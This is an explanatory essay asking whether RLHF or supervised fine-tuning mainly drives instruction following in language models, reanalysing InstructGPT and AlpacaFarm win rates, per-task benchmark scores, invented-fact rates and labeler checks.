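# Is RLHF the main driver of instruction following, and on which tasks?

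## The claim and the training stages it refers to

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. To turn it into an assistant that does what a user asks, developers train it further, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's responses, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI made the method famous in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, and with ChatGPT later that year.

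Many researchers credit RLHF with models' ability to follow instructions. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, write that RLHF "has been lauded as the major catalyst" for the rise of instruction-following models, citing the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). They are reporting others' praise, and the gain they measured themselves was a few points on classification tasks. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, makes the claim himself, writing that the models' skill at adhering to instructions "can largely be attributed" to RLHF. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, use nearly the same words. The idea also appears in general overviews such as *AIGC In China*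 by Li, Fan and Cheng (2023), which attributes ChatGPT's success to RLHF combined with GPT-3.

Sun supports the claim with a theoretical argument. A learner that only copies an expert's examples will eventually make a mistake, reach a situation the examples don't cover, and make more mistakes from there. If it errs at a rate ε per step over T steps, the bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with T²ε. If the learner instead practises in the situations its own actions lead to, and can consult the expert there, the bound grows only with Tε. Sun places training on written examples in the T²ε case and RLHF in the Tε case. This is a reason to expect RLHF to help, but it doesn't measure how much RLHF helped any model on any task. The Tε bound also assumes that the learner can consult an expert, whereas RLHF uses a fallible model of human preferences.

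The developers of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, made the related claim that RLHF fundamentally drives language models' ability to write better than human annotators on some tasks. They cited two studies of ChatGPT, but neither tests the claim, because both compared ChatGPT with people rather than with a similar model that had not gone through RLHF. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and paid crowd workers label tweets and news articles by relevance, stance, topic and framing. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, but the task involved no writing. In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) came closer to testing the claim. They asked ChatGPT to explain in one sentence why a tweet was or was not implicitly hateful, and raters scored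 100 of these explanations against human-written ones. ChatGPT's were clearer (5.39 against 4.68 on a seven-point scale) and about equally informative. However, the human texts were a weak standard for comparison, because they were terse statements of a tweet's implied meaning taken from an existing dataset.

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a different account of what each stage contributes. He describes supervised training on example answers as forming "the base of instruction-following abilities", and training on preferences as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He still defends RLHF, arguing that it carries over to new domains far better than supervised training does, that developers of strong models cannot easily do without it, and that people who think it is only for "vibes" are wrong. He and Sun can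 both regard RLHF as essential and still disagree about which stage teaches a model to follow instructions.

### The stages, followed through one request

Ouyang and colleagues give example prompts to illustrate how customers used OpenAI's models. One asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Suppose the user adds that the story should be no longer than two paragraphs.

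A **base model** is a language model trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3, the starting point for InstructGPT. Given the bear request, a base model continues the text. It might write the story, add further conditions to the request or list more story ideas, because any of these could plausibly come next on the internet. Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fully tuned model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Since Tülu 3 had gone through several kinds of further training, the contrast shows their combined effect but not which of them mattered most.

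**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) is further training on example prompts paired with good responses. For example, a contractor writes a good two-paragraph bear story, and the developers train the model to predict that story token by token when it follows the request (a token is a word or part of a word). The model is still learning to predict text, but now the text is always a good response to a request. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. Researchers call SFT **instruction tuning** when the examples span many tasks phrased as instructions. Two early datasets of this kind, FLAN and T0, consist of existing public language tasks rephrased as instructions.

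The tuned model can now write bear stories, and the next stage collects **preference data**, records of which responses a judge liked better. The developers sample several stories and a labeler ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A ranking also combines different qualities into a single order. If a labeler is charmed by a story that runs to five paragraphs and bored by one that keeps to the limit, her ranking records which she preferred but not why.

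A **reward model** learns to predict these choices. In InstructGPT it began as a copy of an SFT model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. For each pair of responses in a ranking, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training minimizes its average over all the pairs and all the prompts. Here x is the prompt, y_w the response the labeler preferred and y_l the one she ranked lower. The reward model, with parameters θ, assigns the score r_θ. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the labeler prefers the first response. If the reward model scores two bear stories equally, σ gives 0.5 and the pair adds about 0.69 to the loss. If it puts the preferred story 2 points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds only 0.13. If it puts that story 2 points behind, the pair adds 2.13.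 Training therefore pushes the preferred story's score up relative to the other's. Only the gaps matter: adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score has no meaning as an absolute grade.

The last stage is **reinforcement learning**, for which OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Nobody writes or ranks anything here. The model receives the bear request, produces a story and gets a score from the reward model. PPO then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring stories become more likely. What it maximizes, averaged over prompts and responses, is

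$$r_\theta(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π^RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π^SFT(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model gave it. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A story that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the SFT model costs about 3β. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation of the labelers, and a language model that optimizes it too hard can end up with responses that score well and that people dislike. It also ties the final model to the SFT model, so whatever SFT taught or failed to teach carries weight to the end. A variant called PPO-ptx mixes in some ordinary text prediction, to limit losses on other tasks.

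Ouyang and colleagues use "fine-tuning with human feedback" for the whole sequence, including the demonstrations that contractors wrote for SFT. A reader who takes the phrase to mean RLHF will credit RLHF with the effects of both stages. Preference data and reinforcement learning can also be used separately. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preferred and rejected bear stories without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. With AI feedback, another language model does the ranking in place of a person. Preference tuning is the general name for training on preference data with any of these methods. Reinforcement learning can also work without preferences, using a verifiable reward that a program computes. For example, a program could count the paragraphs in the bear story, but it would have trouble judging the story's quality.

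### Three readings of the claim

"RLHF is the main driver of instruction following" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The weakest reading of the claim is that a model trained with RLHF follows instructions better than its base model. Judges can test this by comparing the two models' responses to the same prompts. OpenAI's labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in such a comparison. But InstructGPT had also been through SFT, so the result would look much the same if SFT had produced nearly all of the improvement.

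A stronger reading is that RLHF adds more to instruction following than SFT does. Testing this requires comparing at least a base model, the same model after SFT, and that model after both SFT and RLHF. Lang and colleagues list figures for this comparison using LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Human judges compared each model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the model being tested.

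| Model | Human win rate | Change from previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base model) | 6.5% | |
| After SFT | 44.3% | +37.8 points |
| After SFT and PPO | 55.1% | +10.8 points |

RLHF clearly helped here, and the final model beat the base model by a wide margin, but SFT accounts for more than three quarters of the rise in win rate. Sun's formula "RLHF > SFT" is true of these figures if it means that the RLHF model beats the SFT model, but not if it means that RLHF contributed more than SFT. The figures come from one small model on one benchmark, and points on a win-rate scale are not strictly comparable (going from 6 to 16 may be easier or harder than going from 44 to 54), so each stage's share of the rise is only a rough estimate.

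The order of the stages complicates the comparison. In the standard recipe, RLHF comes second and trains a model that already answers requests, which may leave it less to improve. A fuller test would add a fourth model that goes straight from the base to RLHF. Developers seldom start there for a practical reason. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that RLHF needs a strong SFT model as its starting point to reach good performance efficiently. If the base model produces a usable bear story only once in a hundred attempts, labelers have little to rank. SFT might then be a precondition for RLHF's gain as well as a rival explanation for it. The same survey also gives a reason to expect RLHF to add something that SFT cannot. Judging is easier than writing, so annotators can recognize a better bear story than any they could have written as a demonstration.

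The strongest version of the claim is that RLHF improves instruction following beyond SFT on every type of task. Testing this requires comparing the SFT model with the same model after RLHF, separately on each type of task, because an overall average depends on the mix of prompts. In the InstructGPT data, labelers classed 45.6% of customers' prompts as generation and 11.2% as brainstorming, together about 57%. Classification made up 3.5% and question answering 15%. If RLHF raised the win rate by 20 points on generation and brainstorming and had no effect on other tasks, the overall win rate would still rise by about 11 points, and the reported result would be that RLHF improves instruction following.

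### Fixed answers, open-ended writing and constraints

The tasks that matter most for this question differ in how many responses are acceptable. A **fixed-answer task** has a short answer that an examiner can mark right or wrong, such as assigning a tweet to a topic or saying whether a passage mentions a seal. **Open-ended generation**, such as writing the bear story, has many acceptable responses, some better than others. Ziems and colleagues used a similar division, with 20 classification tasks and 5 generation tasks from the social sciences. They scored classification against existing labels, mostly by macro F1, which averages over the classes so that a model can't do well by ignoring the rare ones. For generation, they asked people to rate the text for qualities such as faithfulness and fluency, and to rank it against other versions.

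The two types of task are usually scored with different measures, which makes gains on them hard to compare. Three points of F1 are not the same amount of improvement as three points of win rate. Training on preference data also prepares a model more directly for win-rate evaluation than for F1, because a win rate is itself a count of preferences.

Some requests are hard to classify as having a correct answer or not. An open question may call for a date or for a page of explanation. Summaries and translations allow many wordings but can still be plainly wrong. The most useful in-between case is a request with an explicit constraint, such as Ouyang and colleagues' example of an answer in two paragraphs or less. The bear story has no correct version, but anyone can count its paragraphs to check whether it meets the limit. Meeting such a constraint is also close to what most people mean by following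 an instruction. The InstructGPT labelers rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7, and separately marked, yes or no, whether it met the constraints in the request and whether it had failed to attempt the right task. A well-written five-paragraph story about the bear could therefore score high for quality and still fail on the constraint.

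## Human ratings in the InstructGPT study

People who credit RLHF with instruction following usually rely on the human ratings that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT. These ratings are good evidence that RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning alone, but much weaker evidence about which tasks it helped with, because the published win rates average over every kind of request.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning as the pattern for 2022 and 2023. Developers have since added DPO, verifiable rewards and, by 2026, many specialist models. The InstructGPT study shows what RLHF added to GPT-3 after one short round of SFT, which may differ from what RLHF adds today.

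### Design of the study

OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates took a screening test, and the researchers favored those who agreed with them about which text was sensitive and which responses were better. The same labelers wrote the demonstrations, ranked the responses used to train the reward model, and did the main evaluation of the finished models.

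Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. These customers were using an earlier InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone. Customers of plain GPT-3 seldom typed instructions, so OpenAI had its labelers write the first batch of prompts themselves. As a result, the stages trained on very different mixtures:

| Training stage | Prompts | Written by labelers | From customers |
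|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 (89%) | 1,430 (11%) |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 (20%) | 26,584 (80%) |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 (100%) |

The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three.

The test set held 3,196 prompts from customers whose prompts the researchers had kept out of training. For each model, they calculated how often labelers preferred its response to one from the 175B SFT model, chosen as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so they judged InstructGPT by a somewhat different standard from the one its reward model had learned.

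### Which comparison isolates RLHF

From worst to best, the order was GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO. A few-shot prompt puts some worked examples in front of the request, so that a base model can pick up the pattern. The PPO-ptx variant, which is the one called InstructGPT, got about the same ratings as plain PPO. Ouyang and colleagues give these figures for the largest models:

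| InstructGPT 175B compared with | InstructGPT's win rate | What InstructGPT had in addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 85 ± 3% | SFT and RLHF |
| GPT-3 175B with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% | SFT and RLHF, but no such prompt |
| SFT model, 175B | 73.4 ± 2% | RLHF |

The 85% figure combines the effects of both training stages. Part of it also reflects GPT-3's failure to treat its input as a task, since giving GPT-3 a good prompt, without further training, lowered InstructGPT's win rate to 71%. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the prompt was chosen from these using the reward model's scores. A longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

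The 85% figure could also have come from the prompts, which customers had written for an instruction-following model. The researchers repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, such as a numbered list of baby names that stops after the second name. The results changed little, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

In the study's most famous result, labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The smaller model was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison shows that the two together outweighed size on these prompts. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size does, but crediting RLHF would also require evidence that the 1.3B SFT model lost to the 175B GPT-3. If the SFT model won, then SFT alone made up for the difference in size.

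The RLHF model's 73.4% win rate over the SFT model is the best evidence in the study for RLHF's own contribution. The effect is large, since labelers preferred the RLHF model's response nearly three times as often as the SFT model's.

For comparison, we can roughly estimate what SFT added to GPT-3 if the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons, which is the assumption behind the reward model's loss function. InstructGPT's odds of beating GPT-3 were 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. Its odds of beating the SFT model were 0.734/0.266, or about 2.8 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the SFT model odds of about 2 to 1 of beating GPT-3, a win rate of 67%.

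This is probably too low. The study includes versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets, and the SFT model beat them about 70% and 73% of the time. Labelers rated both versions above plain GPT-3, so the SFT model should have beaten plain GPT-3 at least as often. By these figures, SFT and RLHF contributed about equally. RLHF's share is larger here than in the AlpacaFarm results that Lang and colleagues list, where SFT accounted for more than three quarters of the improvement.

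However, the assumption behind the estimate doesn't hold very well. Chaining the odds from FLAN through the SFT model to InstructGPT predicts that labelers would prefer InstructGPT to FLAN 87% of the time. When labelers compared the two directly, they preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time (±4 points). The estimate is accurate enough to show that both stages had a meaningful effect, but not which effect was larger.

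### Other differences between the SFT and RLHF models

The 73.4% figure compares the PPO model with an SFT baseline that was not its starting point, so it is not strictly a before-and-after measurement. Ouyang and colleagues trained the baseline for 16 passes over the demonstrations, because longer training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They started PPO from a separate model trained for two passes with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. People's ratings of the PPO models varied little across the several starting points they tried, so this difference probably did not produce the gap. The baseline may even have been stronger than PPO's actual starting point, in which case 73.4% understates the gain.

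A difference in the prompts is more troubling. The test prompts and all the PPO prompts came from customers, but only 11% of the SFT prompts did. Many of the labeler-written SFT prompts were variations on a single instruction, which the researchers generated by swapping in different worked examples. The labeler-written prompts averaged 437 tokens, compared with 115 for the test prompts. Their demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens, compared with 39 for customer prompts. Eighteen tokens is about one sentence, which is too short for a request such as a bear story.

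So the RLHF model had been trained on tens of thousands of requests like those in the test, and the SFT model on about 1,400 such requests. Some of RLHF's advantage may come from that exposure and not from learning preferences. A fairer comparison would use an SFT model trained on 31,000 demonstrations for customer prompts, which OpenAI didn't build. That model would have needed far more written answers, and one could fairly argue that RLHF's advantage is that it can learn from prompts for which nobody has written an answer.

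RLHF also took more human labor and computation than SFT alone. It used rankings for 33,000 prompts on top of the demonstrations, and training the 175B PPO-ptx model took about 12 times as much computation as training the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final PPO settings by people's ratings but the SFT model by the reward model's scores, which may have given PPO a small extra advantage in the human evaluation.

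The comparison also doesn't separate preference data from reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT received both at once. The researchers suggest simpler alternatives for future work, including supervised training on a subset of the comparison data. OpenAI was already releasing models built with a different method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, reports that OpenAI later described text-davinci-002 as trained with a supervised method called FeedME, and only its successor, text-davinci-003, as trained with PPO. Users' impressions of text-davinci-002 are therefore not evidence about reinforcement learning, even though many people thought it was an InstructGPT model trained with RLHF.

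People who worked on InstructGPT have given different accounts of how much RLHF mattered. Long Ouyang, the first author, told Scale (2022) that the team still used supervised learning, but that it was "just not the main one." Scale's article adds that RLHF improved the model considerably more than SFT did. Scale has an interest in that conclusion because it sells human feedback and supplied some of the study's labelers. Paul Christiano, a co-author, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation learning, the approach behind SFT, works nearly as well as RLHF. A commenter on the post objected that RLHF is much more flexible in what it can train a model to do, and that good supervised data would have been harder to produce.

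Christiano's "nearly as well" could be right even with a win rate of 73.4%, because a win rate measures how often labelers preferred a response, not by how much. A model whose answers are slightly better almost every time can have a higher win rate than one whose answers are far better half the time and equally good the rest of the time.

### The mix of tasks behind the average

Labelers sorted the customers' prompts into ten use cases. Ouyang and colleagues report these shares:

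| Use case | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Closed question answering means answering from material in the prompt or choosing from options given there. Extraction means pulling out specified items, such as every place name in an article. These two and classification are the use cases closest to fixed-answer tasks, and together they make up 8% of the prompts.

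Ouyang and colleagues give no win rate for any use case, either in their results or in the appendices on prompts and labelers. The overall figure can't stand in for one. Suppose RLHF did nothing for classification, closed question answering and extraction, so that labelers split evenly between the two models on that 8%. The overall win rate is a weighted average:

$$0.08 \times 50\% + 0.92 \times 75.4\% = 73.4\%$$

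A win rate of 75.4% on everything else would therefore produce exactly the published result. The difference between 73.4% and 75.4% is no larger than the study's margin of error. Other assumptions about the 8% fit almost as easily:

| Assumed win rate on the 8% | Win rate needed on the other 92% |
|---|---|
| 73.4% (the same gain everywhere) | 73.4% |
| 50% (no gain) | 75.4% |
| 30% (RLHF usually makes the response worse) | 77.2% |
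| 0% (RLHF always makes the response worse) | 79.8% |

Even if labelers had preferred the SFT model on all of these prompts, InstructGPT could have reached 73.4% overall by winning four fifths of the rest. If InstructGPT had instead only matched the SFT model on these prompts and on open question answering, which together make up 20.4% of prompts, it would have needed to win 79.4% of the rest.

The overall figure may then mislead someone whose work has a different mix of tasks. For example, a company might use a model half for classification, closed question answering and extraction, and half for everything else. If RLHF has no effect on the first half (a 50% win rate) and a 75.4% win rate on the second, the company's overall win rate is 62.7%.

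The published figure is equally compatible with RLHF failing on fixed-answer tasks and with a gain of the same size on every task. OpenAI probably had enough data to tell which is true. If the test set had the shares above, it contained about 256 classification, closed question answering and extraction prompts. One comparison on each would give a margin of error of about 6 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish a win rate of 50% from one of 73%.

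The shares come from the prompts used for the reward model, and the test set may have had a different mix. Labelers marked 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts as closed-domain, meaning that the response should use only information in the prompt, as in a summary, compared with 11.8% of the test prompts. The test prompts were also shorter, averaging 115 tokens against 199. Both differences suggest that the test set had fewer tasks built around a supplied text, and perhaps that fixed-answer tasks made up less than 8% of it.

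The use cases are also only a rough guide to whether a prompt has a correct answer. The researchers' example prompts for classification include a request to rate sarcasm from 1 to 10 and explain the rating. Their examples of closed question answering include a multiple-choice question about the shape of the earth and a request for the moral of a short story. Their open question answering examples include who built the Statue of Liberty and who was the best human who ever lived. Separate win rates for the ten use cases would have helped, but they wouldn't have cleanly separated fixed-answer tasks from open-ended generation.

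One of the sample responses suggests why the gain over a base model might be smaller when a prompt already sets out what the answer should look like. The prompt is a news article about the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, followed by three numbered questions. GPT-3 answered all three in order, because a numbered list of answers is a likely continuation of a numbered list of questions. It wrongly said that Chief Justice John Roberts announced her death, while InstructGPT correctly named the Supreme Court. But GPT-3 quoted Ginsburg's last statement exactly, while InstructGPT paraphrased it loosely. InstructGPT's advantage is much clearer when the prompt defines "serendipity" and asks for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote more definitions and repeated the request after each one. Both examples come from a handful that the researchers selected, and neither includes a response from the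 SFT model, so they illustrate the combined effect of both training stages.

### FLAN and T0 as alternatives

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of the 175B GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, with about a million examples each. Labelers preferred the FLAN version to the SFT baseline in 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version in 26.8%. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 versions were better than plain GPT-3 and about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt.

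The researchers describe the FLAN and T0 versions as "slightly worse" than the SFT baseline, which is hard to reconcile with their losing more than 70% of comparisons. All three models started from GPT-3 and learned by predicting example answers, without any preference tuning. With the same kind of training, 13,000 examples close to customers' requests beat a million examples from public datasets about as decisively as InstructGPT beat the SFT baseline. The choice of SFT examples mattered roughly as much in this study as adding RLHF.

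Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. Public datasets consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of customers' prompts, whereas generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also think public datasets lack the variety of real users' prompts. The missing win rates by use case could test the first explanation. If task mix is the reason, FLAN should lose by less on classification than on stories.

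A critic might object to how OpenAI chose which versions of these models to test. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and picked the one whose responses to customers' prompts scored highest with the reward model. That reward model was trained on judgments from the labelers who would later rate the responses. The researchers might have picked a different copy if they had selected for classification accuracy.

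The objection to choosing copies by their reward model score does little to weaken the human evaluation. That method should have favored FLAN and T0, since it selected the copies closest to the labelers' preferences. The FLAN version's score had also leveled off after about 400,000 examples, so another copy would probably have done no better. The objection is stronger when the result is treated as a general verdict on FLAN and T0. OpenAI built its own versions, used about 1% of T0's 96 million examples, chose the copies by a standard unrelated to either dataset, and had people judge them on customers' requests. The study shows that FLAN and T0 prepare a model poorly for those requests, but not how they compare with RLHF on classification.

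### Ratings for constraints and invented facts

The labelers' separate yes-or-no marks measure instruction following in the narrow sense better than their preferences do. Labelers found explicit constraints, not counting those about safety, in 26.3% of the reward model's training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that the PPO models met such constraints more often than GPT-3 did, and failed to attempt the right task less often. The whole procedure therefore improved instruction following in this sense but, as with the 85% win rate, a comparison with GPT-3 doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT that preceded it.

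The researchers also found that InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when a constraint was hard for a language model to track, such as a fixed number of sentences. One sample prompt supplied a news article and asked for one bullet point of evidence for a positive trend in the job market and one for a negative trend, with rules about dashes, capitals and periods. GPT-3 ignored the request and continued the article. InstructGPT wrote two correctly formatted bullets but missed some of the request's purpose. It began the first with "One bullet point of evidence of a positive trend" and went on to say what the evidence "could be", whereas the labeler who wrote a demonstration for the same prompt gave the unemployment figures.

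On invented facts, a separate rating for the SFT model changes the picture. Labelers checked responses to closed-domain prompts for information that wasn't in the source text. Ouyang and colleagues highlight that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, at 21% against 41%. The company's January 2022 announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also gives the rate for SFT, with results pooled across model sizes:

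| Rating | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains invented information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Response is appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

SFT cut the rate of invented information by more than 33 points compared with GPT-3. The rate for the model with RLHF added was lower than GPT-3's but more than twice the SFT model's, so RLHF doesn't explain the improvement over GPT-3. RLHF did improve appropriateness, though SFT accounts for about 7 of the 9 points gained.

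The SFT model's low rate may partly reflect short answers, since a one-sentence response has little room for invention. In a different test, the SFT model produced the least toxic text but also the text that labelers liked least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its responses there may have been very short or degenerate. If short answers do help explain the low rate, RLHF may have given up some accuracy for fuller answers, which would be worthwhile in a bear story but not in a summary of a contract. Whatever the reason, RLHF made the SFT model worse by this measure on customers' closed-domain prompts.

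### Labelers who produced no training data

The main evaluation used the same labelers whose rankings had trained the reward model, so InstructGPT might have learned their personal tastes. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same two companies who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original group.

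As a second check, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the rankings of four groups, and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to new labelers.

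These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT won by matching the tastes of 40 particular people. They are weaker evidence that it would satisfy the people who wrote the prompts. Labelers had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, and to save money, most comparisons were judged by only one labeler. The new labelers came from the same pool of paid contractors, so neither check would have detected a preference common to that pool, such as one for longer answers.

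## Benchmark scores before and after RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues published no win rates by type of task, but they tested their models on public datasets, each scored separately by a program. At the largest model size, RLHF barely changed scores on sentiment classification, raised them on an entailment test and a truthfulness test, and lowered them on reading comprehension and translation.

### The InstructGPT models on public datasets

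The scores below are for the 175B models, on a scale of 0 to 100. PPO-ptx, the variant trained with ordinary text mixed in, is InstructGPT. The TruthfulQA prompt included six sample questions with answers. The prompts for the other datasets included no examples (zero-shot).

| Dataset and task | Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: is a snippet of text positive or negative? | Accuracy | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
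| RTE: does a passage support a conclusion? | Accuracy | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| HellaSwag: which ending fits a paragraph? | Accuracy | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2: answer a question from a passage | F1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC: answer a series of questions about a passage | F1 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| DROP: compare or count things in a passage | F1 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
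| WMT 2015: translate French into English | BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| TruthfulQA: answer questions that invite a common myth | True and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

On SST, RTE and HellaSwag, a program chose among the possible answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave them. A base model therefore couldn't lose points by continuing the prompt instead of answering, so the classification scores may understate how much further training helps someone who has to read the model's replies. On the other datasets, the model wrote an answer, and the program cut it off at the first line break. F1 here measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, unlike the macro F1 used for classification. BLEU compares the words and phrases in a translation with those in a reference translation.

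The 175B GPT-3 already classified sentiment correctly about 90% of the time, so further training had little room to improve it. The 175B SFT and PPO models' scores differ by 11 snippets out of 872, which could easily be chance. At 1.3B, GPT-3 scored 59.2%, not far above guessing, while the SFT model scored 87.3% and the PPO model 81.7%. SFT therefore accounts for the whole gain at this size, and the model with RLHF did somewhat worse. Much of the gain probably came from recognizing what the prompt asked for, because the 1.3B GPT-3 reached 84.2% without further training when the prompt included 15 labeled examples.

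RTE, which tests entailment, is also a classification task, and here RLHF does seem to have helped. In one example, the passage reports that a magnetic-levitation train is technically ready for commercial use, and the question is whether it follows that the train is in commercial use. GPT-3 and the SFT model did only a little better than guessing, while the PPO model answered 70.4% of questions correctly. RTE has 277 questions, so the gain over SFT amounts to 37 questions, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

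With 15 worked examples in the prompt, however, the SFT model scored 70.0% and the PPO model 71.1%, a difference of three questions. RLHF seems to have helped the model work out the task from the instruction alone, without making it much better at judging whether a conclusion follows. That is still an improvement in instruction following on a fixed-answer task, but it didn't happen at every model size. The 1.3B models all scored close to 50% before and after RLHF.

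Translation is a writing task, but the PPO model's score was about a third lower than the SFT model's. A good translation can get a lower BLEU score because its wording differs from the reference, so a freer style may explain part of the drop. Adding 15 sample translations to the prompt narrowed the gap between the SFT and PPO models from 12.7 points to 8.5.

The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which has questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The SFT model's answers were true 51.5% of the time but both true and informative only 27.1% of the time, so nearly half of its true answers were uninformative. The PPO model's answers were true 75.5% of the time and both true and informative 75.2% of the time. RLHF appears to have made the model more accurate and less evasive.

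The size of this gain depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the sample questions with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the PPO model scored 38.2% for answers that were both true and informative, against 25.7% for the SFT model. Language models trained to rate the answers produced all these scores. Ouyang and colleagues also collected human ratings, and they describe the improvement over GPT-3 in those ratings as small but significant.

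RLHF raised scores on entailment, a classification task, and lowered them on translation, a generation task, so it is too simple to say that RLHF improves generation but not classification. The results fit better with the idea that RLHF helped when the model had to infer what sort of answer a person wanted, and hurt when the score depended on a brief answer in the expected words. Eight datasets are too few to establish this, and two others add little evidence. WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, has only 104 questions, and the SFT and PPO models' scores differ by three questions.

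Summarization would be a useful test, but the published scores appear to contain an error. The scores for news articles and Reddit posts are identical to three decimal places for all 12 models, which is almost impossible with two different datasets. Whichever dataset the scores come from, SFT raised the 175B model's score from 19.6 to 22.5, and PPO raised it only to 22.7.

### Reading comprehension with worked examples

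On DROP, the 175B PPO model scored 14.4 points below GPT-3, and the SFT model was already 11.7 points below it. About four fifths of the loss therefore appeared with SFT, before any reinforcement learning. But this is true only when the prompt has no worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models with a few solved passages in front of each question:

| Dataset, with worked examples | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
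|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

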